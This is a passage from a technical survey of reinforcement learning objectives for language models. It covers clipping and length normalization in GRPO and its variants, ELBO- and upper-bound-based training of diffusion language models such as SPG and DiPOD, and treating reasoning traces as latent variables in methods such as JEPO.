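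Their explanation relies on a language model usually having one dominant next token. In a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions, and this share rose to 92% during training. If an update makes the dominant token slightly less likely, the rare tokens gain probability, and some of their ratios exceed the upper limit. Clipping then removes the positive-advantage gradients that would raise these tokens further but keeps the negative-advantage ones, so on average it pushes the rare tokens back down and reduces entropy. If the dominant token becomes more likely instead, the ratios of some rare tokens fall below the lower limit. Clipping then keeps only the gradients that raise those tokens, which increases entropy.

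With random rewards and both limits set 0.2 away from 1, the upper clip had the stronger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. In a randomly initialized model, which has no dominant tokens, entropy stayed roughly constant. Park and colleagues' proof covers a simplified policy with separate parameters for every context, so they also tested a real model. They copied it partway through training and changed only the clipping in its next update. The lower clip again raised entropy, and the upper clip reduced it by two to three times as much.

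Lower entropy does not guarantee better answers. Random rewards reduced entropy in all three model families, but in Shao and colleagues' experiments mainly Qwen models improved. Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy rise along with entropy in runs without clipping.

With correct rewards, removing the upper clip helped a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model find more solutions. In the table, pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, and mean@32 is the average accuracy of those attempts. Both are averages over four math benchmarks and three training runs:

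| Clipping | pass@32 | mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Removing the upper limit increased the variety of solutions without changing average accuracy much. It also made MATH-500 results vary much more between runs, so the upper limit may still help keep training stable.

### Length normalization

The policy gradient uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. GRPO divides this sum by the number of tokens. This biases its estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, even on the first update of each round, when every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

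When a response's advantage is divided evenly among its tokens, a wrong response with an advantage of −1 gives each token a weight of −0.01 if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Among correct answers, the bias favors short ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this problem in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and argued that it contributes to the growth in response length during training, which other researchers had taken as a sign of more careful reasoning.

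*HPO* (2026) notes that when correct answers are rare, a GRPO update contains many more terms with negative advantages than positive ones. On hard problems, the tendency to favor long wrong answers should therefore matter more than the tendency to favor short correct ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate bias between prompts. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the division multiplies the update by 2 at $p = 0.5$ and by 4.6 at $p = 0.05$. With large groups and ignoring the length bias, GRPO's unclipped gradient raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$, so very hard and very easy prompts count for more than they do in the expected reward. Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

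### DAPO, CISPO and GSPO

In DAPO, one of three other 2025 methods that change the clipping or the ratio, Yu and colleagues set the upper clipping limit farther from 1 than the lower one. This lets the probability of rare tokens rise more before clipping applies, and Park and colleagues' analysis explains why the higher limit slows the loss of entropy. DAPO also divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each response's length, so a token in a long response counts as much as one in a short response. Its *dynamic sampling* replaces prompts on which every response gets the same reward.

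The Chinese company MiniMax introduced CISPO to keep clipping from removing rare but important tokens from the update. CISPO clips the ratio but uses the clipped value as a fixed weight on the gradient of the token's log-probability, so a token outside the clipping range still contributes. Under random rewards, this weight multiplies an advantage that averages zero, so the expected gradient is zero at every ratio. If Shao and colleagues' explanation is right, random rewards should lose their systematic effect under CISPO, so training this way would be a useful test.

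GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clipping applies to entire responses. If one token's probability triples in a response of 1,000 tokens and the rest stay the same, GRPO's ratio for that token is 3, but $s_i$ is only 1.001. When a whole response counts as one action, clipping gives a lower bound on expected reward. GSPO does not restore this bound, because the result requires the full ratio without the exponent $1/|y_i|$. The exponent also brings back the division by length in the gradient.

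| Method | Ratio | Effect of clipping | Division by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Per token | Removes some gradients outside the range | By each response's length |
| Dr. GRPO | Per token | Same as GRPO | None |
| DAPO | Per token | Same, with a higher upper limit | By total tokens in the group |
| CISPO | Per token | Limits the weight but keeps the gradient | By total tokens in the group |
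| GSPO | Per response | Removes the gradient of whole responses | Through the exponent in the ratio |

Research papers from the second half of 2026 still build on GRPO. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) starts from the version that divides by both response length and standard deviation. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) also normalizes by the standard deviation but uses separate lower and upper clipping limits, as in DAPO. These papers show which objectives researchers use as baselines, but leading companies may use different ones for their own models.

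## Reinforcement learning for diffusion language models

A diffusion language model has no fixed writing order, which makes the probability of a response impractical to compute. Several reinforcement learning methods for these models therefore use the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-probability, and push it down when a response scores badly.

### Writing text by filling in masks

A *masked diffusion language model* learns to predict the hidden tokens in a text from the visible ones. Training picks a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability $t$. To answer a prompt, the model starts with a fully masked response. In each round it predicts every masked token but keeps only some of the predictions, until no masks remain. It can keep several tokens per round, so it may need far fewer rounds than there are tokens.

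Most of the experiments below use LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. In a typical setup it writes 256 tokens in 128 rounds, completing one block of 32 tokens at a time, from the leftmost block to the rightmost. In each round it keeps the two most confident predictions in the current block.

The same response can arise in many orders. Suppose the model fills in one token at a time in a random order $\sigma$. The response's probability along that order is a product of predictions, each of which depends on the tokens already visible. Its overall probability is the average over all orders:

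$$\pi_\theta(x \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\prod_{i} \pi_\theta\big(x_{\sigma(i)} \mid c,\ \text{tokens already visible}\big)\right].$$

Two tokens have two orders, but 256 tokens have about $10^{507}$. The order is a latent variable, and averaging over it is as hopeless as the integral in a VAE. Moving the logarithm inside the average gives the ELBO, which has a convenient second form:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,z_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid z_t, c)\right],$$

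where $z_t$ is the response with a random share $t$ of its tokens masked. One pass through the network gives an estimate, and dividing by $t$ makes up for the tokens left visible. Pretraining maximizes the same quantity.

The gap is zero when every order gives the response the same probability. This would happen if all the network's predictions came from one consistent joint distribution, but nothing in the architecture enforces that. The bound also assumes a random order, while LLaDA fills in its most confident tokens first, two at a time, so even the exact random-order likelihood would not quite match the probability that the model produces a response in practice.

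### How the bound falls without the probability

An early method, d1, avoids the average over orders by masking the whole response and multiplying the token probabilities from a single pass, as if the tokens were independent. UniGRPO puts the ELBO into the GRPO objective instead. FPO, first developed for flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models, puts it into the policy gradient. For a response with advantage $A$, and leaving clipping aside, FPO's update follows

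$$A\,\nabla \text{ELBO} = A\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x \mid c) - A\,\nabla g,$$

where $g$ is the gap. The last term widens the gap whenever $A$ is negative.

A two-token response shows how far the bound and the probability can separate. Let $a$ be the response's probability along one decoding order and $b$ its probability along the other. The true log-probability is $\log\frac{a+b}{2}$, and the bound is $\frac{1}{2}(\log a + \log b)$. Suppose the response is bad and training lowers $a$ while $b$ stays the same:

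| $a$ | $b$ | True probability | True log-probability | ELBO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.80 | −3.51 | 2.71 |

Treating the bound as exact gives a probability of 3%, but the model still produces the response 45% of the time. Lowering $a$ further sends the bound toward minus infinity, while the true probability cannot fall below 45%.

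The bound's gradient makes the problem worse. In the second row, the bound has a slope of 500 in $a$ and 0.56 in $b$, so training mostly acts on the path whose probability is already near zero. The true log-probability has a slope of 1.11 in both. Wang and colleagues, who developed SPG, use a similar two-token example to show that the smaller probability dominates the ELBO's gradient. This helps when the response is good, because the ELBO can be high only if every order makes the response likely.

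### An upper bound for bad responses

SPG (*sandwiched policy gradient*) raises the ELBO of responses with positive advantages and lowers an *evidence upper bound* (EUBO) for those with negative advantages. Its objective is a lower bound on the advantage-weighted log-likelihood, $\mathbb{E}[A \log \pi_\theta]$. This quantity differs from the expected reward, though the two have the same gradient at the policy that produced the responses.

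The upper bound comes from an inequality associated with the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence. With importance weights $w = p_\theta(x,z)/q(z \mid x)$ and any $\beta \ge 1$,

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_q\big[w^\beta\big].$$

Raising the weights to a power before averaging gives the large ones more influence, and the $1/\beta$ outside the logarithm only partly undoes this. For the earlier weight that is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the true value is 1.61, and the upper bound is 1.86 at $\beta = 2$ and exact at $\beta = 1$.

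In the two-path example, making one path unlikely lowers the upper bound with $\beta = 2$ only from −0.11 to −0.45. Training has to make both paths unlikely to lower the bound to −3.51, and the true log-probability is then at most −3.51. With this bound, the more likely path has the steeper slope.

For a real response, the expression inside the logarithm is a product over every token and every round, which is very hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues therefore give each token its own logarithm:

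$$\tilde U = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \mathbb{E}_{t,\,z_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{1}(i\ \text{masked})\;\pi_\theta(x_i \mid z_t, c)^\beta\right].$$

They prove that adding a constant independent of the model's parameters makes this an upper bound. Training can leave the constant out because its gradient is zero.

The constant is enormous, however. If masking is spread evenly over $T$ steps, it is $(n^2/\beta)\log T$ for a response of $n$ tokens, or about 212,000 nats with 256 tokens, 128 steps and $\beta = 1.5$. A log-probability is never above zero, so an upper bound that high guarantees nothing. Without the constant, $\tilde U$ can fall below the true value. Suppose one order gives a two-token response a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, and every prediction along each order is also 1 or 0. The true log-probability is then −0.69, but $\tilde U$ with $\beta = 1.5$ is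 −0.92. The argument for $\tilde U$ therefore depends on the direction of its gradient, which puts more weight on the contexts where the model is most likely to produce the bad token.

Estimating $\tilde U$ from a few samples introduces another error. The logarithm is outside the average, so the estimate is too low on average, just as a multi-sample bound is below the log-likelihood. Wang and colleagues used two masked copies of each response because of memory limits. If only one copy masks a given token, the estimate's gradient for that token is the gradient of its log-probability, and $\beta$ has no effect. They also tried a looser bound that they could estimate without bias, but it did worse. With $\beta = 1$ on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, the looser bound scored 57.9%, compared with 66.4% for the biased estimate of $\tilde U$.

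Their preferred version of SPG averages the ELBO and $\tilde U$ for bad responses. The ELBO part is easier to estimate and keeps the gradient from vanishing on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. They prove that the best mixing weight gives a less noisy gradient than either bound alone, but they fix the weight at one half instead of computing the best one. The mixture is not an upper bound, so the version with the best results lacks the guarantee that motivated the method.

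### Which parts of SPG helped

Wang and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on two sets of math problems, on Countdown, and on Sudoku puzzles with a 4 × 4 grid. For Sudoku, the prompt included three solved examples. The table shows accuracy averaged over response lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens:

| Treatment of bad responses | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.5% | 31.7% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
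| UniGRPO (ELBO) | 80.0% | 36.4% | 48.2% | 63.0% |
| SPG, ignoring them | 77.4% | 32.7% | 45.5% | 68.8% |
| SPG, lowering the ELBO | 80.9% | 37.4% | 67.1% | 82.4% |
| SPG, lowering the EUBO | 81.6% | 36.7% | 69.3% | 86.1% |
| SPG, lowering the mixture | 83.1% | 38.4% | 69.9% | 90.0% |

Learning from bad responses mattered a lot, even when training lowered the wrong bound. Replacing the ELBO with the mixture added 1.0 to 2.8 points on three tasks and 7.6 on Sudoku. In the Sudoku runs, the ELBO version improved quickly and then leveled off early. Exploitation of the gap might produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the gap.

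Some of the largest gains came from better mask sampling. The standard ELBO masks tokens anywhere in the response, but LLaDA generates block by block, so it rarely encounters most of these patterns. SPG picks a random block, leaves the earlier blocks visible, fully masks the later ones, and masks random tokens in the chosen block. On Countdown, this raised the EUBO version from 45.4% to 69.3% and the mixture from 62.8% to 69.9%. Using four masked copies of each response instead of two raised the mixture to 81.8%, although its MATH500 score fell slightly.

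Wang and colleagues also tested the opposite mistake, raising an upper bound on good responses. Using the EUBO for both good and bad responses lowered accuracy on Countdown from 69.3% to 48.5% but barely changed it on MATH500. Using the mixture for both lowered accuracy on Countdown by only 0.6 points.

### Double drift

In *DiPOD*, Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing the right bound for each response is not enough. They describe a "double drift" in which the ELBO first diverges from the log-likelihood, and then its gradient diverges from the true policy gradient. Even for good responses, the ELBO can rise while the likelihood falls.

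They accept that SPG's ideal objective is a valid lower bound that can become exact at the optimum. Their objection is that this does not make the individual gradient steps correct. The two-path example bears them out. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, the slopes are:

| Quantity | Slope in $a$ | Slope in $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| True log-probability | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| ELBO | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Upper bound, $\beta = 2$ | 1.33 | 0.67 |

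The true gradient weights the two paths equally. Although both bounds are valid, the lower bound's gradient gives more weight to the less likely path, and the upper bound's gradient gives more weight to the more likely one. All three gradients are equal when $a = b$, where the bounds are tight.

DiPOD tries to keep the model near such points. In its ideal form, it alternates between two stages. In the first, *self-distillation*, the current policy generates responses and the model then maximizes its ELBO on them, without rewards. If this works perfectly, the distribution of responses stays the same and the gap disappears. The second stage takes ordinary policy-gradient steps using FPO, SPG or a similar method.

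Running the first stage to convergence each time would be slow. The practical version instead adds a small ELBO term to every update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \Big[G(x_i) + \lambda\,\nabla \text{ELBO}(x_i)\Big],$$

where $G$ is the original gradient estimate for a response, $m$ is the number of responses, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is usually 0.05. The policy gradient explains why such a term might help. When the responses come from the current policy, $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero, so

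$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \text{ELBO}\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla g\big].$$

On average, the added term only pushes the gap down, but it can still change the policy because the same parameters determine both the gap and the likelihood.

In FPO without clipping, adding this term is the same as adding $\lambda$ to every advantage. Wang and colleagues had tried a much larger shift for the SPG paper, using the lowest value in each batch so that no advantage was negative. Every update then raised a lower bound, but accuracy on Countdown reached only 25% with a simple policy gradient and 32% with GRPO. A small $\lambda$ leaves most of the penalty on bad responses in place.

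### The improvement theorem

Jiang and colleagues prove that the ideal version of DiPOD improves the expected reward under certain conditions. Their proof extends the earlier observation that a bound has the same slope as its target where the two touch. If the gap is never negative and its slope changes at a rate of at most $K$, then

$$\|\nabla g\| \le \sqrt{2Kg}.$$

A steeper slope would carry the gap below zero within a short distance. A small gap therefore limits the error in the gradient, though only loosely if $K$ is large. For a sufficiently small learning rate, a policy update from the distilled model $\bar\theta$ to $\theta'$ satisfies

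$$J(\theta') \ge J(\bar\theta) + \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\|\nabla J(\bar\theta)\|^2 - k^2\,\bar g\Big),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gap on the distilled model's own responses and $k$ is a constant. The update improves the expected reward whenever the true gradient is larger than $k\sqrt{\bar g}$.

The theorem assumes that the network can represent each policy it reaches with no gap, and that self-distillation gets close to the best possible ELBO. It also compares the new policy with the distilled one, so if imperfect distillation makes the policy worse, the whole cycle can lose reward even though the second stage gains some. For SPG, the proof uses the ideal upper bound, not $\tilde U$, and requires that bound's gap to shrink along with the ELBO's. The practical algorithm never runs self-distillation to convergence, so the theorem does not cover it.

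### Where the gap was measured

To observe the gap directly, Jiang and colleagues used a model that writes two tokens, each either A or B, in a random order. It has only six parameters, so they could compute the likelihood, the ELBO and the exact gradient updates without sampling. The model started with no gap. The rewards were 0.8 for AA, 1 for AB, 0.7 for BA and 1 for BB.

Over 1,500 updates, the gap grew substantially under FPO. It grew less under SPG but was still considerable. Adding the ELBO term kept the gap small with both methods. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can open a gap in a model that began without one, even when training uses SPG's upper bound. The experiment tracked the gap but not the reward, so it does not show how much the growing gap lowered the reward.

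Jiang and colleagues then trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on the same four tasks as SPG, but without solved examples in the Sudoku prompts. With 256-token responses, the accuracies were:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.5% | 36.6% | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.2% | 37.0% | 75.4% | 25.8% |
| SPG | 84.2% | 37.8% | 52.0% | 25.1% |
| SPG with DiPOD | 84.9% | 40.0% | 80.1% | 97.6% |

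The model solved 16.8% of the Countdown problems before any reinforcement learning, and FPO lowered that score. The gains on Countdown and Sudoku are far larger than anything in SPG's comparison of bounds, but several details make the gains hard to interpret.

Jiang and colleagues warn that results can differ substantially between random seeds. They used the seeds from the SPG code for every method, which makes the comparison fair but does not show how much the results vary from seed to seed. Their Sudoku runs tended to settle near 25%, 40% or 100%, so a jump from 25% to 98% may partly reflect which level a run happened to reach. Their SPG run on Countdown scored 19 points below the 70.7% that Wang and colleagues published for responses of the same length.

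The advantage did not extend to other response lengths:

| Task | Method | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | SPG | 68.8% | 52.0% | 70.3% |
| Countdown | SPG with DiPOD | 44.5% | 80.1% | 55.5% |
| Sudoku | SPG | 44.4% | 25.1% | 40.6% |
| Sudoku | SPG with DiPOD | 25.0% | 97.6% | 36.4% |

Averaged over the three lengths, SPG alone did slightly better on Countdown, at 63.7% compared with 60.0%. The weight on the ELBO term also had to fall in a narrow range. With 256-token responses, Countdown accuracy was 55.5% at a weight of 0.03, 80.1% at 0.05, 71.1% at 0.06 and 52.7% at 0.07. Each figure comes from a single run, so the peak could be partly luck.

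Jiang and colleagues did not measure the gap in LLaDA. They infer that it grew because rewards were unstable and adding the ELBO term improved results. This is reasonable indirect evidence, but a term that rewards the model for reproducing its own responses could also stabilize training in other ways. Averaging a response's probability over many sampled orders before taking the logarithm would give a tighter lower bound, as in an importance-weighted autoencoder. The gap would be at least as large as the difference between that bound and the ELBO, but estimating this difference would take many passes through the network for each response.

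A robotics experiment supports the method less directly. It used FPO++, an improved version of FPO, to train a simulated humanoid to copy recorded movements. A single round of self-distillation before training took about a minute and a half and sped up learning on all six movements. The experiment didn't tighten the bound again after that, so it tests whether a better starting point helps, not whether the method controls drift during training.

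### More accurate estimates of a loose bound

Some methods continue to use the ELBO for good and bad responses and concentrate on estimating it well. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models*, started from an objective that replaces the probability ratio with

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m d_j\right),$$

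where $d_j$ is the change in the ELBO estimate from masked copy $j$ since the model generated the response. The exponential ties the copies together, so training must keep the calculations for all of them in memory at once. In practice, this limited the method to about four copies.

Their method, BGPO, replaces this expression with a sum that training can process one copy at a time. For a good response it uses $e^d \ge 1 + d$, and for a bad one Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. Multiplying by a bad response's negative advantage reverses the second inequality, so both cases give a lower bound on the original objective. At the first update on a batch, every $d_j$ is zero, so the two objectives have the same value and gradient.

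Using the same inequality for both kinds of response makes the bound invalid for one of them. When Lin and colleagues tried this with two updates per batch, MATH500 accuracy fell from 44.9% to 42.1% or 43.1%, depending on which inequality they used. In the standard version, with one update per batch, increasing the number of copies from 1 to 16 raised accuracy from 43.5% to 45.7%.

BGPO's bound lies below an objective that already contains the ELBO, so it does not reduce the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. Using more copies estimates the ELBO more accurately but does not tighten it, because the averaging is outside the logarithm. Lin and colleagues measured the bias of their gradients against an ELBO gradient computed with 256 copies, so their test cannot detect error from using the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood.

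Even so, their results show that lowering the ELBO of bad responses does not always ruin training. VRPO-OL, an ordinary ELBO-based method, reached 84.8% on Countdown, and BGPO reached 87.5%. Both scores are higher than those of SPG and DiPOD, although the training and decoding settings differed. On Sudoku, VRPO-OL and BGPO reached only 26.1% and 26.9%, close to the lowest level at which Jiang and colleagues' runs settled.

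The ELBO has also worked at a much larger scale. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained diffusion language models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters, using a clipped objective whose probability ratio comes from changes in the ELBO, for both positive and negative advantages. The models generate text in blocks, and a special attention pattern lets one pass through the network score every block of a masked response. Clipping removes the incentive to lower a bad response's ELBO beyond a set amount in one batch, but the ratio returns to 1 for the next batch, so the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood could still grow over many updates.

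The 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5% across 33 benchmarks in its more careful mode, compared with 72.4% for its predecessor. The new model had also learned to revise tokens it had already written, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone the ELBO. Still, the result shows that developers could use the ELBO with negative advantages in a large model without an obvious collapse.

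### Likelihood estimates and loss design

In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the choice of likelihood estimate with the choice of training objective for image generation. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, mainly to follow prompts that specify objects, colors and positions. One likelihood estimate was based on the ELBO and needed only the finished image. The other added up the log-probabilities of every step that produced the image.

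Choi and colleagues trained models with four different objectives, using the ELBO and their preferred sampler. The models scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts. The model trained with GRPO, the only objective with clipping, scored lowest. The ELBO-based method reached 0.95 about 4.7 times as fast as FlowGRPO, an earlier method that uses the step-by-step estimate. Choi and colleagues conclude that how the likelihood is estimated matters more than the design of the loss.

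Much of that speed came from the sampler. The step-by-step estimate requires random noise at every step, while the ELBO also works with a deterministic sampler that needs about 10 steps instead of 40. With the noisy sampler, the ELBO was only 1.24 times as fast as FlowGRPO. The step-by-step estimate could also reach a score of 0.95 with guidance, a technique that improves images but doubles the compute needed for sampling.

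An objective can also train well without being a faithful bound. Choi and colleagues tried three ways of weighting the noise levels in the ELBO. Only the weighting that makes it a true lower bound on the log-likelihood trained unstably. The other two worked well, although they no longer bound the original log-likelihood in the same way. Choi and colleagues did not test language models, but SPG's results on Countdown suggest something similar, since changing the masking pattern or the number of copies often helped more than changing the bound.

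## Reasoning traces treated as latent variables

In a diffusion language model, the latent variable is the order in which the model fills in tokens. A model that reasons before it answers has a different one, the reasoning itself. Given a question $x$, the model writes a *chain of thought* $z$, also called a reasoning trace, and then an answer. Many chains can lead to the same answer, so the probability of the correct answer $y$ is a sum over all of them:

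$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

The sum over possible reasoning traces has far too many terms to compute, so several recent methods take its logarithm as their target but train on a lower bound. These methods need a reference answer but no program to check answers, so they can also train on material such as mathematical proofs.

### The bound in JEPO

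Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, apply Jensen's inequality directly to this sum:

$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big].$$

To estimate the right-hand side, the training code samples a chain of thought from the model, appends the reference answer, and runs one pass through the network to get the answer's log-probability. The method is called JEPO, for Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization.

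The bound is an ELBO whose approximate posterior is the model's own distribution over chains, written without seeing the answer. Its gap is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(z \mid x, y)\big),$$

where the true posterior $P_\theta(z \mid x, y)$ gives more weight to chains that make the correct answer likely. The gradient has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big].$$

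The first is an ordinary policy gradient for the chain, with the answer's log-probability as the reward. The second is supervised learning, which trains the model to give the reference answer after whatever chain it has just written.

The logarithm creates the gap. $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is an average over chains, so sampling can estimate it and its gradient without bias. The VeriFree method does this by using the answer's probability as the reward instead of its log-probability. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that VeriFree learns nothing if the model starts with almost no chance of producing the reference answer. Long answers always have this problem. Even at 0.9 per token, a 500-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, while its log-probability is a manageable −53.

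The logarithm also changes how much weight each question gets. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning with 0–1 rewards weights each question's gradient of $\log P_\theta$ by the model's accuracy on that question. A question the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets a fiftieth of the weight of one it solves half the time. Training on $\log P_\theta$ removes this factor.

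### Two policies that the bound ranks wrongly

Suppose policy A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 after every chain. Policy B writes a good chain half the time and a useless one otherwise. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after a good chain and 0.01 after a useless one.

| Policy | Chance of a correct answer | Target | Single-sample bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | −1.20 | −1.20 | 0 |
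| B | 45.5% | −0.79 | −2.36 | 1.57 |

B is right more often, but the bound is higher for A because the logarithm of 0.01 is low enough to outweigh B's good chains. Policy A could be a model that ignores its reasoning and guesses from the question.

Averaging the answer's probability over at least four chains before taking the logarithm, as in an importance-weighted autoencoder, corrects the ranking. B's bound rises to −1.57 with two chains, −1.22 with three and −1.05 with four, while A's stays at −1.20.

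The bound can rank two fixed policies wrongly without training moving from one to the other. Starting from B, the first gradient term makes good chains more frequent, as the target's gradient would. The problem comes from the second term, the supervised learning. The target's gradient weights each chain in proportion to how likely it makes the answer, so 99% of this learning goes to B's good chains. The single-sample bound weights chains equally, so half of it goes to training the model to state the correct answer after a chain that doesn't support it.

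### When the bound is tight

Tang and colleagues point out that the bound is tight if every chain the model might write gives the correct answer the same probability. A model that always writes a sound derivation and then answers correctly meets this condition, but so does a model whose answer depends only on the question. The second case is the equivalent of posterior collapse in a variational autoencoder (VAE). JEPO's approximate posterior is not conditioned on the answer, so unlike a VAE's encoder, it cannot learn to move away from the prior toward the decoder's posterior.

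The bound mathematically rewards uniform answer probabilities, but that training produces models that ignore their chains is only inferred from indirect evidence. On short-answer math problems, Tang and colleagues got better results when they multiplied the supervised term by a weight between 0 and 0.01, although the bound's true gradient has a weight of 1. They speculate that a large weight makes the model memorize the answer whatever the chain contains. Such memorization would be expected if training closed the gap by making the model ignore its chains, but ordinary overfitting to the training answers would look the same. They did not test whether the trained model's answers depended on its chains.

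### Results with and without checkable answers

Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on three kinds of data. The first was MATH, which has 7,500 training problems with short answers that a symbolic algebra program can check. The baseline was reinforcement learning with that checker, which had the advantage of training on the score the experiment measured. The baseline did best on the training problems, followed by the four-sample bound and then the single-sample bound. On the test problems, the four-sample bound did about as well as the baseline. The 70-billion-parameter model trained with the four-sample bound reached about 70% accuracy, modestly better than the baseline, but it also moved further from the original model.

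The four-sample bound beat the single-sample one even though both used four chains per update. It also tracked the training reward more closely. Raising the number of samples from 1 to 8 gave more reward for the same distance from the original model. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that more samples make the gradient noisier, as in autoencoders, but the tighter bound still performed better at these sample sizes.

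The second dataset, Numina, has about 22,000 problems, and the checker cannot handle at least 40% of them. An answer might be an inequality with many equivalent forms, for example. The baseline improved slightly faster on the checker's score. When a language model also judged the answers that the checker rejected, JEPO scored slightly higher than the baseline, especially on the problems that the checker could not handle. A combined method, which used JEPO only when no sampled response passed the check, did well on both scores.

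The Numina results also show that the target, $P_\theta(y \mid x)$, is only a proxy for correctness even before a bound replaces it, because it counts only one wording of the answer. JEPO raised the probability of the reference answers on test problems, but the baseline did not, although its accuracy improved. The baseline rewards any equivalent answer, so it can make correct answers more likely overall without favoring the reference wording.

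The third dataset contained about 58,000 proofs. Tang and colleagues measured only the probability that the trained models assigned to the reference proofs, since grading new proofs was too unreliable. JEPO did better than supervised training on the proofs at both model sizes. Here the supervised term needed a weight of about 1, and without it progress stalled at a worse level. They suggest that a chain for a proof is only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof itself. JEPO's advantage over training without chains is some evidence that the outlines help. But the measure was the four-sample bound, so part of any difference between two models that both write chains could come from the gap.

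### Showing the answer to the approximate posterior

JEPO's chains come from the question alone, so on a hard question few or none of them lead to the answer. The alternative is a full ELBO, with an approximate posterior $q$ that sees the answer while it writes the chain:

$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x, y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big).$$

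In the example, chains sampled from the exact posterior for policy B would be good 99% of the time. Using that posterior would close the gap without changing the policy, and the bound would correctly rank B above A.

The new danger is that $q$ can copy the answer into the chain. If the chain contains "so the result is 42", the model will almost certainly answer 42, and the first term of the bound will be close to its maximum. A subtler version is *rationalization*, where $q$ produces a chain that justifies the answer it was given. Neither helps at test time, when the model has to write a chain without seeing the answer.

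The KL term penalizes leaks, because the question-only model $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ is unlikely to write the correct answer without working it out. If its chance of guessing 42 is one in a thousand, writing 42 adds 6.9 nats to the penalty. But a genuine derivation can be penalized more. If $q$ writes one of 2,000 tokens and differs from the question-only model by 0.01 nats per token, the penalty is 20 nats, so a short chain that leaks the answer can score higher.

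Even the exact posterior can consist mostly of bad chains, because it weights chains by whether they lead to the answer, regardless of whether their steps are valid. If the model derives the answer to a hard question once in 10,000 tries and guesses it once in 1,000, ten of every eleven chains in the posterior are guesses. Training on them raises the probability of that answer to that question, so the target improves along with the bound, but the memorized guess is useless on new questions. This is a failure to generalize rather than exploitation of the gap, although both can produce chains that the answer doesn't depend on.

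### Learning from chains written without the answer

Zhou and colleagues start with a separate model for $q$, which receives a correct answer as a hint. In pilot experiments, $q$ behaved unexpectedly when trained on the bound. They worried that it would learn shortcuts such as leaking answer tokens into the trace.

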